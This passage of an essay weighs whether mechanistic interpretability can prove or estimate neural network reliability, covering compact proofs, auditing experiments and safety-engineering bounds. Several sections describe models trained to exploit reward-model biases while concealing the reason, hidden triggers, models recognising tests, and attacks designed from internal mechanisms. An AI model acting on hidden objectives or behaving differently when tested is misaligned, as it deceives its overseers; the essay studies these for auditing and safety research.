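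The estimate is also limited because the description of the inputs is learned from examples, and a log of past questions can easily miss rare ones. Even a perfect account of the model couldn't give the right failure rate if that description omitted the questions that cause the failures.

ARC's plan to search for the most dangerous distribution of inputs could help, because the developer wouldn't need to know in advance what users will send. The search could in principle cover inputs that nobody can produce. ARC gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. A mechanistic estimate might show that the model would respond badly to that input. The search would cover only the distributions that the developer's mathematical description can express, and each estimate would depend on how well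 the explanation describes the network. A proof that covered every input in a stated range would remove the need to know how common each one is.

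## Can partial understanding be turned into a proof?

A proof can cover every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tested, but it has to allow for everything the network might do with them. If the maker of the half-opened adding machine can't rule out any behaviour of the sealed box, they can't prove anything about the whole sum. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this requirement to test incomplete accounts of small networks, by proving minimum levels of accuracy from what they understood.

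The method relies on a verifier, a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of how they work and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound has to be valid even if the explanation is false. Otherwise, as Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, the explanation could be just a claim of high accuracy. A verifier that always returns 0% is valid but useless. One that runs the network on every possible input returns the exact accuracy, but for most networks this would take far too long. A good explanation should allow a bound close to the true accuracy with much less computation.

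An explanation saves the verifier work when it shows that one calculation covers many inputs. Where the explanation leaves something out, the verifier must either check every case or assume the worst. Gross and colleagues call the second option pessimal ablation: the verifier assigns each unexplained component the value that would do the most damage, rather than a neutral value.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

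Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with 8,320 weights, to read a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. On average, the networks got 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists right.

Each network has a single attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention, relative to the other numbers, by about 3.4, so in the list 12, 41, 40, 7, the 41 gets about 77% of the attention and the 40 gets almost all the rest. The order of the numbers hardly matters. This account leaves out many small effects, and the copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7.

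The team wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this account. Four of them show the range, with the guaranteed accuracy averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | What it uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 140 trillion (2⁴⁷) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The head averages what it copies, and order hardly matters | 34 million (2²⁵) | 95.3% |
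| Sub-cubic | Larger numbers also get more attention | 2 million (2²¹) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic with a quick limit on attention errors | Attention also depends almost entirely on a number's size | 2 million (2²¹) | 31.6% |

The cubic proof gets its name from the roughly 64³ combinations it checks. Because the attention head averages what it copies, a list with two distracting numbers gives a mixture of the results for lists with only one of them. If neither distracting number can cause a wrong answer alone, the two together can't either. The verifier therefore needs to check only combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. It assumes the worst-case order, which is one reason the bound is lower than the true accuracy.

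The sub-cubic proof puts all numbers well below the largest into one group and assumes the distraction is the group's most harmful member. If this assumption leads to a wrong answer, the proof counts every list in the group as wrong. It also counts a list as wrong if another number comes too close to the largest.

Shorter proofs generally gave lower guarantees. A short proof replaces the network with a simplified description, and every difference between the two lowers the guarantee. Among proofs of the same type, however, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the description more closely.

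The reduction in computation grows with the length of the list. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4%.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from considering parts of the network separately. Suppose one part adds a number *y* to the right answer's score and another part subtracts it, where *y* can be anything from 0 to 63. The total effect is always zero. But a verifier that handles each part alone must allow for the first part adding 0 while the second subtracts 63, which can never happen. Gross and colleagues reduced such losses by working out which quantities vary most and keeping those together. Without this step, the sub-cubic guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

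They also counted how many numbers it would still take to describe the network fully if the structure assumed in each proof were exactly right. Brute force requires about a billion, because it treats the network as a table with 64 scores for each list. The cubic proof requires about 16,000, and the shorter proofs require between 4,000 and 8,000. Since 4,000 is about half the number of weights, the account of this very simple transformer is still far from complete.

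### Compounding structureless errors

Gross and colleagues identified compounding structureless errors as the main obstacle. These are small, noise-like deviations from the explanation, and anyone writing a proof must assume that they build up from one step to the next.

Suppose that a network computes its answer in ten steps, and that the explained part gives the right answer a lead of 5 points. Each step adds an unexplained deviation of up to 0.01 points. It also doubles any earlier deviation that points in one particular direction, and halves deviations in all other directions. If nobody knows how the deviations line up, the verifier must assume that every step doubles them:

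| Steps completed | Largest deviation if every step halves it | Largest deviation if every step doubles it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 5.11 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 10.23 |

By the ninth step, the worst case is larger than the 5-point lead. The guaranteed accuracy is then zero, even if the real deviations never exceed 0.02 and the network never makes a mistake.

The networks that find the largest number have this problem even though they have only one layer. Their attention scores come from multiplying four matrices (grids of numbers). In one network, the team set aside the main patterns in each matrix and found that what was left changed the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85. This is harmless, because raising a number by one adds about 7 to its score on the same scale.

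But finding 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, which a short proof should avoid. The best shortcut gave a limit of 5.67, a faster one gave 97, and the crudest gave 2,732. With a limit of 97, the verifier can't rule out that the network attends more to a 30 than to a 43. Using this faster method instead of a tighter one reduced the network's guaranteed accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, finding more mechanisms won't be enough to make short proofs tight.

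### Groups and clocks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried the method on a task for which other researchers had published two conflicting explanations. Networks with one hidden layer received two ways of rearranging five objects, and had to name the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 possible pairs. The team found a more complete explanation based on symmetries in the weights, and its verifier worked as follows:

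1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which this network prefers the right answer. The symmetry makes the margin the same for every pair, so one run is enough.
3. Limit how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin exceeds this limit, the real network must be right.

The verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, and took about a third as long as brute force. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks. The team inspected these and found that many departed from the explanation in ways it had not noticed before.

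One of the earlier explanations gave a bound of 0% for every network. It described individual neurons correctly but didn't specify how they combine, so the worst case was always an error. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues don't conclude that it was false, because a low bound can also result from needlessly pessimistic assumptions in the proof. They regard a high bound as strong evidence for an explanation. Experiments that interfered with the network gave weaker evidence, because the ones that had seemed to support the earlier explanation gave similar results in a network that it could not fit.

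Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add on a clock with 59 hours, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. The main network's 512 neurons approximate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. The error of this approximation, measured on all inputs, was 3–5%, but the best upper limits the team could prove quickly were 48–70%. Some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, and the team could not efficiently calculate how much these errors cancel out. The limits apply to the description of the neurons, not to the network's answers, which were right for all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

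### Proofs about models the size of GPT-2

*Evaluating Explanations*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), calls compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations, but notes that nobody knew how to get informative bounds for much larger models. Work in 2026 has reached models the size of GPT-2, with over 100 million weights, by proving narrower claims.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) proved that a circuit in such a model chooses correctly between a single and a double closing quotation mark on 1,280 prompts. Running the prompts would establish that too, but the proof also shows that the choice stays correct under any change of up to 0.01 in each number of the circuit's final internal state. No finite set of runs could cover all such changes.

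However, the circuit comes from a modified language model. After failing to verify circuits in their original form, Somani removed some of the model's operations and replaced selected attention heads with short programs. For a similar task with brackets, only a circuit that included all 144 attention heads was exact. The guarantee covers only the 1,280 prompts, and there is a known counterexample outside them.

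In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) left GPT-2 unchanged and asked how far an interpretable stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder, can depart from it when somebody rewords a sentence. For each test sentence, they defined a continuous region of internal activity that contains the effects of swapping words for synonyms. In an early layer, they could typically prove that every number in the autoencoder's reconstruction was within 1 of the model's own value, but rewording can change the model's own activity by about that much.

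The proven limit rose in later layers, but so did the largest errors the researchers could find, so overcautious proofs are not the only cause. Retraining one autoencoder cut its proven limit by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features were certain to stay in the top 20 after rewording. Current verifiers also can't track the region through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff approximated it separately at each layer. The proofs in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also hold only near single inputs, and those that span several layers cover only four layers of an artificial transformer.

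### Which inputs a guarantee covers

The proofs about networks that find the largest of four numbers cover every list the networks can receive, so no list is out-of-distribution. But each proof guarantees only an average accuracy over all the lists. A guarantee of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 lists unproved, and a user who sent only those would have no guarantee.

For example, the copying is unreliable for numbers from 0 to 5. Only 1,296 lists, about one in 13,000, consist entirely of these numbers, so a network could get all of them wrong and still be more than 99.99% accurate overall.

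A developer can recalculate the guarantee for a particular user. The proof divides the lists into groups and bounds the accuracy on each, so the developer only has to weight each bound by how often the user sends lists from that group. If the developer doesn't know those frequencies, the safe figure is the lowest bound. Gross and colleagues warn that the new guarantee may be poor if the user's mix of lists is very different from the original one, because the proof may be too coarse for the lists the user sends most often.

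A proof over every input also requires a definition of the right answer for every input. This definition is easy to write when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has written one for all the questions people ask a chatbot. A proof about a language model is more likely to cover a stated distribution or a fixed list of prompts, as Somani's does, and it then guarantees nothing about other inputs. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Gross and colleagues did not account for this rounding, but they expect that existing methods can.

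### Relaxing the worst case

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case bounds with typical-case estimates. ARC, which funded their research, uses this approach in its mechanistic estimates. In the ten-step example, the estimate would treat the direction of each deviation as random unless there is a reason not to. In a network with thousands of directions, a random deviation would rarely line up with the direction in which it doubles, so the estimated total would be close to 0.02 instead of 10.23.

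Unlike the worst-case bound, the estimate is not a guarantee. If an unusual input pushed every deviation in the doubling direction and produced a wrong answer, a user would get no warning from the estimate. The worst-case bound allows for such an input, but a bound of zero gives a user no reason to rely on the network for any input.

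## Is it easier to predict a failure than to vouch for reliability?

A proof of reliability has to cover everything the unexplained part of a network might do. Predicting a failure is easier, because a single input can confirm the prediction. Suppose the maker of the half-opened adding machine finds that a broken lever stops it carrying from the units to the tens, and predicts that 17 + 25 will come out as 32. Something in the sealed box might correct the error, but one run will show whether it does, because the run tests the whole machine, including the box. If the maker finds the lever in good order instead, no single run can show that the box never overrides it.

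To predict a failure, one only has to show that the output is wrong for some input. Finding one faulty mechanism is enough, provided that it takes effect. Vouching for reliability means showing that the output is right for every input in a given range, so finding a sound mechanism is enough only if nothing else can override it.

Even a poor account of a network can therefore help testers find failures. If they use it to list 100 possible weak points and 95 turn out to be wrong, they can still try all 100 and find five real faults. But if they use it to classify 100 kinds of input as safe and five are not, there may be no quick test to find those five before users do.

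Predicting a failure has only a limited advantage. To confirm the failure, a tester must be able to produce the input and recognise the wrong answer. Nearly every model also fails on some input, and confirming one failure doesn't show how often users will encounter it.

### Attacks designed from the inside

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) constructed a failure using a partial account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens and can't see the page, so it has to count characters. In one prompt, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. A space and the word "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. "Tin" would fit, bringing it to 46. Haiku adapted to all 28 line widths the team tried, from 15 to 150 characters, usually by the third line.

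Some of the attention heads involved attend from one line break to the previous one. The team examined these heads on a wider range of text and found that in records of changes to computer code, they sometimes attended to the characters "@@" instead. Those records use "@@" as a divider, so it is a sensible place to start a count. The researchers suspected that "@@" would mislead the model in ordinary prose, where it has no such role.

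They inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads now attended to "@@" as well as to the line break, which disrupted the model's prediction of a new line. That prediction had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion. They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the most likely next token. The few that severely disrupted the prediction came mostly from computer code, and pairs that drew more of the heads' attention away from the line break tended to be more disruptive. Inserting characters also disrupted the model's answers when they asked it directly to compare two lengths.

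Their account didn't explain how the model combines the lengths of earlier lines into a single width, how it allows for uncertainty in its count, or how it handles words made of several tokens. They still confirmed the failure. But the account could not have supported a claim that Haiku breaks lines correctly in all prose, and neither could its success at 28 widths.

A tester with no access to the heads could also have found the effect. A computer could try all 8,836 pairs of the 94 printable characters, excluding the space, on an ordinary keyboard. But the tester would first need a reason to put stray characters into prose and watch the line breaks.

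An older example comes from image recognition. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., OpenAI, 2021) found neurons in the model CLIP that responded to a subject in several forms. One fired for photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. Since writing could activate the same neuron as the thing itself, a written label might mislead the model. Indeed, CLIP recognised an apple but classified it as an iPod once the researchers had stuck a paper label saying "iPod" on it. They also made it mistake a poodle for a piggy bank by laying dollar signs over the picture, which activated a neuron connected with money. Understanding a few neurons was enough to design these attacks, but it did not show that CLIP would be reliable on pictures without writing.

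### Audits for hidden motives

In auditing experiments, investigators try to find what is wrong with a model that someone else has deliberately made faulty. For Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it expected to score highly with a reward model, a program that grades a language model's answers during training. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the language model first learned from invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal the reason.

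Four teams investigated without knowing the motive. The three with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. This comparison can't show how much the weights contributed, because the fourth team also lacked the training data, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that earlier successes on this task depended crucially on that data.

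Their own 2026 version separated the two. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated using different sets of tools: conversation with the model, a search of the training data, a sparse autoencoder, and a natural language autoencoder, which describes internal activity in words. The researchers trained both autoencoders on general data that did not include the invented documents. To win, an agent had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases of reward models.

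Without the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder won 12–15% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any combination. It had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a biased reward model.

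When agents could search only the collection that contained the invented documents, they often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. The natural language autoencoder added nothing in this set-up. Agents with more data did worse because they tended to look for the cause in the later stages of training. When agents had all the data, the autoencoder raised their win rate.

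The natural language autoencoder mainly helped agents connect the model's odd habits to their cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. Knowing the cause matters for new inputs. Someone who knows only that the model adds chocolate to recipes can't predict how it will answer a medical question, but once they know that it exploits the listed biases, they can check the list, which includes a reluctance to recommend seeing a doctor.

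Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron before retraining to find the ones behind the new behaviour. The planted faults included secret triggers, broad misbehaviour that followed from narrow training, and traits that one model had acquired from another's seemingly unrelated outputs. The neurons they identified helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and the method needed no autoencoder or labelled examples. It detects only what changed, so it could miss a fault that both versions of the model share.

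They also studied models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Such models score worse on questions about it, but most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, in some cases with a mechanism resembling a secret trigger. This suggests that the right prompt could bring the knowledge back, a prediction that a tester can check.

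### What a clean audit is worth

A win rate of 15% is a real improvement on 3%, but it means that 85% of the agents missed a motive that was there, even though their task was to explain the model's misalignment. Suppose that a model is equally likely to have a hidden motive or not, and that an auditor detects such a motive 15% of the time and never reports one that doesn't exist. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability of a hidden motive is

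(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5) ≈ 46%

The clean audit lowered the probability of a hidden motive by only four percentage points, whereas a positive finding would have raised it to 100%. Real auditors also make false accusations, and these win rates don't show how often, because every run used a model that had a hidden motive.

Ten clean audits would reduce the probability to about 16% if the audits succeeded or failed independently, but they may not. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the autoencoder on a later layer of the same model, its descriptions often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Repeated audits at that layer could therefore all miss the motive.

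The team found another gap, between tests and real conversations, when it looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. The descriptions showed such signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding and on 26% of the problems in a standard programming benchmark, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. The researchers consider these figures useful for comparing tests, but not for measuring how often the model was suspicious. If a model can recognise tests, a clean record on them may not carry over to ordinary use.

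On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the descriptions of the model's activity revealed suspicion less often than its own written reasoning did. The team had read the activity at only 50 randomly chosen tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. If suspicion were visible at 20 tokens out of 5,000, a sample of 50 would miss it about 82% of the time. Sampling explains only part of the result, because the descriptions showed no sign of suspicion even at tokens next to a written admission of it.

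Researchers could correct for missed cases if they knew how often a method misses them, but they lack the examples needed to measure that rate for deliberate deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model told to play a deceptive character may just be following instructions, so a detector that catches it won't necessarily catch a model that deceives for reasons of its own.

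### Nanda's argument

Some supporters of interpretability hope it will do much more than improve the chance of finding faults. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggests in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. He points out that developers can otherwise learn that a jailbreak exists only by finding one that works. A similar argument applies to deception, because a deceptive AI could produce exactly the outputs its testers hope for, but disguising its internal computation seems much harder.

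Nanda (2025), an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, once accepted this argument but rejects it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda objects that it counts the flaws of behavioural tests against them while assuming that interpretability has no equally serious flaws. Current interpretability tools introduce errors of their own, and a researcher who finds no deceptive mechanism can't tell whether there is none or whether the search missed it. Nanda also asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough.

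Nanda takes high reliability to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and neither internal nor behavioural evidence seems likely to provide it for AI systems far more capable than people. Nanda still recommends using both, because they tend to fail for different reasons. Two independent methods that each catch 80% of problems would together catch 96%. Reaching 99.9% would take five such methods, and it is hard to establish that methods are independent.

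In the comments on the post, a reader mentioned a deception detector with a reported accuracy of 95–99%. Nanda replied that it would be shocking if such detectors exceeded 99% confidence on new kinds of input to new generations of models, though this might be possible in a well-studied setting.

Nanda is less sure about what AI systems might achieve if they did the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research, such as inspecting every feature of a model in detail. Tigges and colleagues have begun something like this by having AI agents describe each neuron in a language model. But a description of every part may not be enough. *Difficulty classes for alignment properties* argues that searching for deceptive circuits or suspicious features doesn't address "deep deceptiveness", in which deception arises from steps that look harmless individually. Similarly, an adding machine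 with only three columns returns 300 for 600 + 700, even though each column works correctly.

Nanda thought that reading a model's written reasoning would probably be an easier safeguard than interpretability, but this part of the argument has weakened. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This strengthens the case for looking inside models, but it doesn't make a search that finds nothing any more conclusive.

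Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also lowered its ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from reverse-engineering networks to working on practical problems where it can measure progress.

### Searching a copy

A reader of Nanda's post proposed a way around the problem of proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever the last 0.1% might contain. They would then be vouching for the simplified model rather than the original.

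The replies raised two difficulties. Existing explanations recover far less than 99.9%, even of the small parts of models that researchers choose to explain. A simplified model may also contain more than its builders realise, because the exact strengths of its features could carry unnoticed information, or a feature could mean something slightly different from its label.

Most researchers keep running the original model and search for faults in a copy, which may be a circuit, a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction or a set of descriptions in words. To conclude that the original is safe, they must show both that the copy contains no dangerous mechanism and that the original does nothing dangerous that the copy leaves out. They usually support the second claim with an average score on familiar inputs, which a rarely active mechanism would hardly affect. Barez and colleagues include this "proxy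 fidelity problem" in their list of open problems.

The sparse autoencoder in the auditing experiment, for example, had no feature for biased reward models, so an agent could have examined all its features without finding the real model's motive. A copy can also look better than the original. The circuit for sentences about Mary and John gave the right name in most of the cases that GPT-2 small got wrong.

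A suspicious finding in a copy is easier to check than a reassuring one, because researchers can test it by intervening in the original model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while another part of the prompt offered a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its internal activity did. The team rewrote those descriptions so that even numbers carried a penalty, converted the difference back into internal activity and added it to the real model. This made odd answers more common, and it worked better than random changes. The behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, but the experiment did test the suspicion on the original model. If the descriptions had mentioned nothing unusual, the team would have had no particular change to try.

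### Ruling out other influences

Researchers can sometimes prove that a network will never fail in a particular way if everything that affects its output has to pass through a few known components. Suppose the later part of a network receives only one number from the earlier part, stored in 16 bits. That number has at most 65,536 possible values, so a tester can run the later part on all of them. If none leads to a forbidden output, no input to the network can produce one, even if nobody understands the earlier part. The test doesn't show that the network's answers are correct, because the earlier part may still send the wrong number.

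The networks that find the largest of four numbers have a bottleneck of this sort. The first three numbers can influence the answer only through the single attention head, which is one reason Gross and colleagues could prove so much about these networks. Larger transformers usually lack such bottlenecks. Each component adds its output to a running total that all later layers read, so almost any component can influence the answer.

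Character counting in Haiku shows why it is hard to vouch for reliability. Gurnee and colleagues found that six directions of internal activity captured 95% of the variation between the average patterns for different counts. Removing these directions had a large effect only where the next token should be a line break. This is good evidence that the model uses them to break lines, but other activity in the same layer can also affect the result. Even if only these six directions mattered, their values, stored as 16-bit numbers, would have 2⁹⁶ possible combinations (about 8 × 10²⁸), too many to test one by one.

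Engineers can also rule out some failures without understanding the network. If every payment has to go through a simple program that rejects amounts over £100, the network can't make a larger payment. But the program only blocks failures it can detect, so the network could still pay £50 to the wrong person.

Testers can also rule out failures by trying every possible input, if there are few enough. The networks that add on a 59-hour clock have only 3,481 possible inputs, so testing them all is quick and requires no explanation of how the networks work. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of just ten tokens, which is far too many to test.

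Even a small network can need many tests. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) asked how many labelled examples it takes to prove that a trained network computes exactly the intended function. They proved that the number can grow exponentially when the network has even slightly more capacity than necessary, although some functions need only a few examples.

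For example, suppose that a network receives 40 inputs, each 0 or 1, and has a spare unit that activates only when all 40 match a particular pattern, overriding the correct answer. There are 2⁴⁰ patterns, about 1.1 trillion, and each test rules out only one. Without looking inside the network, a tester would have to try every pattern to be certain that no such unit exists.

Ruling out a hidden override is much easier for someone who can read the weights. The spare unit's weights show which pattern activates it, so in a network with a dozen units, an inspector could rule out an override by checking each unit, without running the network. In a large network, the same override could be spread over thousands of weights that also serve other purposes, and an inspector who had explained most of them could still miss it.

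## How complete must an account be?

An inspector who can't rule out a hidden override can still limit the harm it could do, by finding out how often the explained part of the network decides the output. Let G mean that the known mechanism governs an input: the network gives the same output as the explained part would give alone. Let F mean a failure, or wrong output. Every failure happens either with G or without it, so

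P(F) = P(F | G) × P(G) + P(F | not G) × P(not G)

where P(F | G) is the failure rate on governed inputs. The inspector doesn't know the failure rate on the other inputs, P(F | not G), so the safe course is to set it to 1. P(G) is also at most 1, which gives

P(F) ≤ P(F | G) + P(not G)

Even if the known mechanism never makes a mistake, it must govern at least 99.9% of the new inputs to guarantee at most one failure in 1,000 this way. If an account matches 95% of a network's outputs on familiar inputs, the lowest limit it can guarantee on the failure rate for those inputs is 5%, and it guarantees nothing on new ones. If the sealed box in the half-opened adding machine determines the answers to 5% of an office's old sums and 60% of its new ones, the limit on the failure rate rises from 5% to 60%.

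That is the most favourable reading of "explains 95%". If an account instead explains 95% of the variance in a layer's activity, we can't get a value for P(not G) from it. Even close agreement on outputs may not be enough. GPT-2 small was wrong on only 0.9% of the sentences about Mary and John, but the hand-built circuit disagreed with the model on about 1.4% of them, so the circuit can't be used to guarantee a failure rate below 1.4%.

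An inspector can estimate P(not G) by running the explained part alone on a sample of the new inputs and comparing its outputs with the network's. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 inputs without a disagreement to show that P(not G) is below one in 1,000. Checking the network's answers directly would take about as many inputs, but the comparison doesn't require anyone to know the right answers.

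The inspector can do better by testing the unexplained part instead of assuming the worst about it. Suppose the known mechanism never errs and governs 95% of the new inputs. The overall failure rate stays below one in 1,000 if the network fails on less than 2% of the remaining inputs (0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001). About 150 tests on those inputs without a failure would show that with 95% confidence. The inspector would have to run about 3,000 inputs to find those 150, but someone would have to mark only 150 answers. An account with a 5% gap can be useful in this way if it identifies the inputs in the gap.

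### Two rules that fit every past answer

It takes much less to make a claim about reliability more probable than to guarantee it. Suppose that a model follows either a sound rule or a shortcut, that both rules fit every answer it has given so far, and that a developer thinks them equally likely. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | sound rule) / P(evidence | shortcut)

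Both rules predict the same answers on familiar inputs, so any number of further answers on such inputs has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds even. If 80% of models with the sound rule have some internal sign, such as a certain kind of attention head, and 20% of models with the shortcut have it, then finding the sign multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. This raises the probability of the sound rule from 50% to 80%.

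The developer could also test the model on inputs where the rules disagree. If a model with the sound rule gets 95% of these right and a model with the shortcut gets 5% right, each right answer multiplies the odds in favor of the sound rule by 19, and each wrong answer divides them by 19.

| Evidence | Probability of the sound rule |
|---|---|
| A million more familiar answers, all right | 50% |
| Sign present | 80% |
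| Sign present, one right answer where the rules disagree | 99% |
| Sign present, one wrong answer where the rules disagree | 17% |
| Sign absent, one right answer where the rules disagree | 83% |
| Sign absent, three right answers where the rules disagree | 99.9% |

A single test of this kind is stronger evidence than the sign. The calculation assumes the three tests are independent, but they wouldn't be if all three inputs shared some other cue. The sign is most valuable when nobody can run such a test, either because nobody knows which inputs would distinguish the rules or because a wrong answer would do serious damage.

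The figures of 80% and 20% also have to be estimated. Li and colleagues could calculate such rates from their 270 small models, but a developer with one large model would have to guess, and might well guess too low a rate for models with the shortcut. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the danger to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found activity related to the people's emotions, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues review evidence that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random.

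Searching widely has the same effect in the Bayesian example. If a researcher looks for any of 50 possible signs, and each one appears by chance in 5% of models with the shortcut, about 92% of those models will show at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Even if every model with the sound rule also shows one, finding a sign raises the probability of the sound rule only from 50% to 52%.

The list of rules may also be incomplete. Some of the bracket models followed neither of the two rules the researchers had in mind. If the developer gives 10% to an unknown third rule and splits the rest evenly between the two known rules, and models with the third rule always have the sign, then finding the sign raises the probability of the sound rule to 65% instead of 80%.

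### The possibly perfect channel

Engineers of nuclear and aircraft systems need much higher probabilities than these, and have worked out how to combine an argument from a system's design with its record. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) uses the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Two systems monitor the reactor for danger, and either can shut it down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was only that it fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults.

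Littlewood and Rushby call such a component "possibly perfect". Perfect means that it will never have a critical failure from a design fault, however long it runs. An assessor who has studied the design can give a probability that it is perfect. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. The whole system fails only if both channels fail, and the simple one can fail only if it is imperfect, so

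P(system fails) ≤ P(complex channel fails and simple channel is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The probability that the simple channel contains a fault, p_B, can be multiplied by the other channel's failure rate, p_A, because whether the simple channel contains a fault doesn't change from one demand to the next. The resulting bound already allows for a faulty simple channel that fails every time the other one does. Multiplying the two channels' failure rates would be a mistake, because a difficult demand may make both fail at once. With p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01, the system's probability of failing on a demand is at most 1 in 100,000. Establishing that from the system's record alone would take about 300,000 demands without a failure.

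The argument is especially useful for new kinds of input. A change in the demands can raise p_A but not p_B, because a perfect channel handles every demand. Even if the complex channel failed on every new demand, the probability of a system failure would be at most 1%.

Assessors don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and their doubts about the two may be linked. Suppose an assessor thinks the engineers were equally likely to have been careful, which would make p_A 0.0001 and p_B 0.001, or careless, which would make them 0.0019 and 0.019. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the products is 1.8 in 100,000, nearly twice the product of the averages. Littlewood and Rushby showed that, under plausible assumptions, estimates of three quantities are enough for a safe bound. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended the approach in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* to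 a "quasi-perfect" channel, for assessors unwilling to claim that a component will never fail.

A single system can benefit in the same way. In *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*, the same team lists judging a system's chance of never failing in its lifetime as one of two uses for such claims. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance of surviving *n* independent uses as

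P(no failure in n uses) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

where *p* is the probability that the system has no faults and *q* is its failure rate if it does have them. The first term doesn't shrink as *n* grows. The second does, and a clean record limits how quickly. Suppose that an assessor is 90% sure from the design that a system is faultless, and it then passes 1,000 tests. Taking the worst possible value of *q*, the prospects compare as follows with those of an assessor who knows nothing about the design and treats all failure rates as equally plausible:

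| Further uses | Chance of no failure, 90% sure of the design | Chance of no failure, record alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | At least 97% | 50% |
| 9,000 | At least 93% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | At least 90% | 0.1% |

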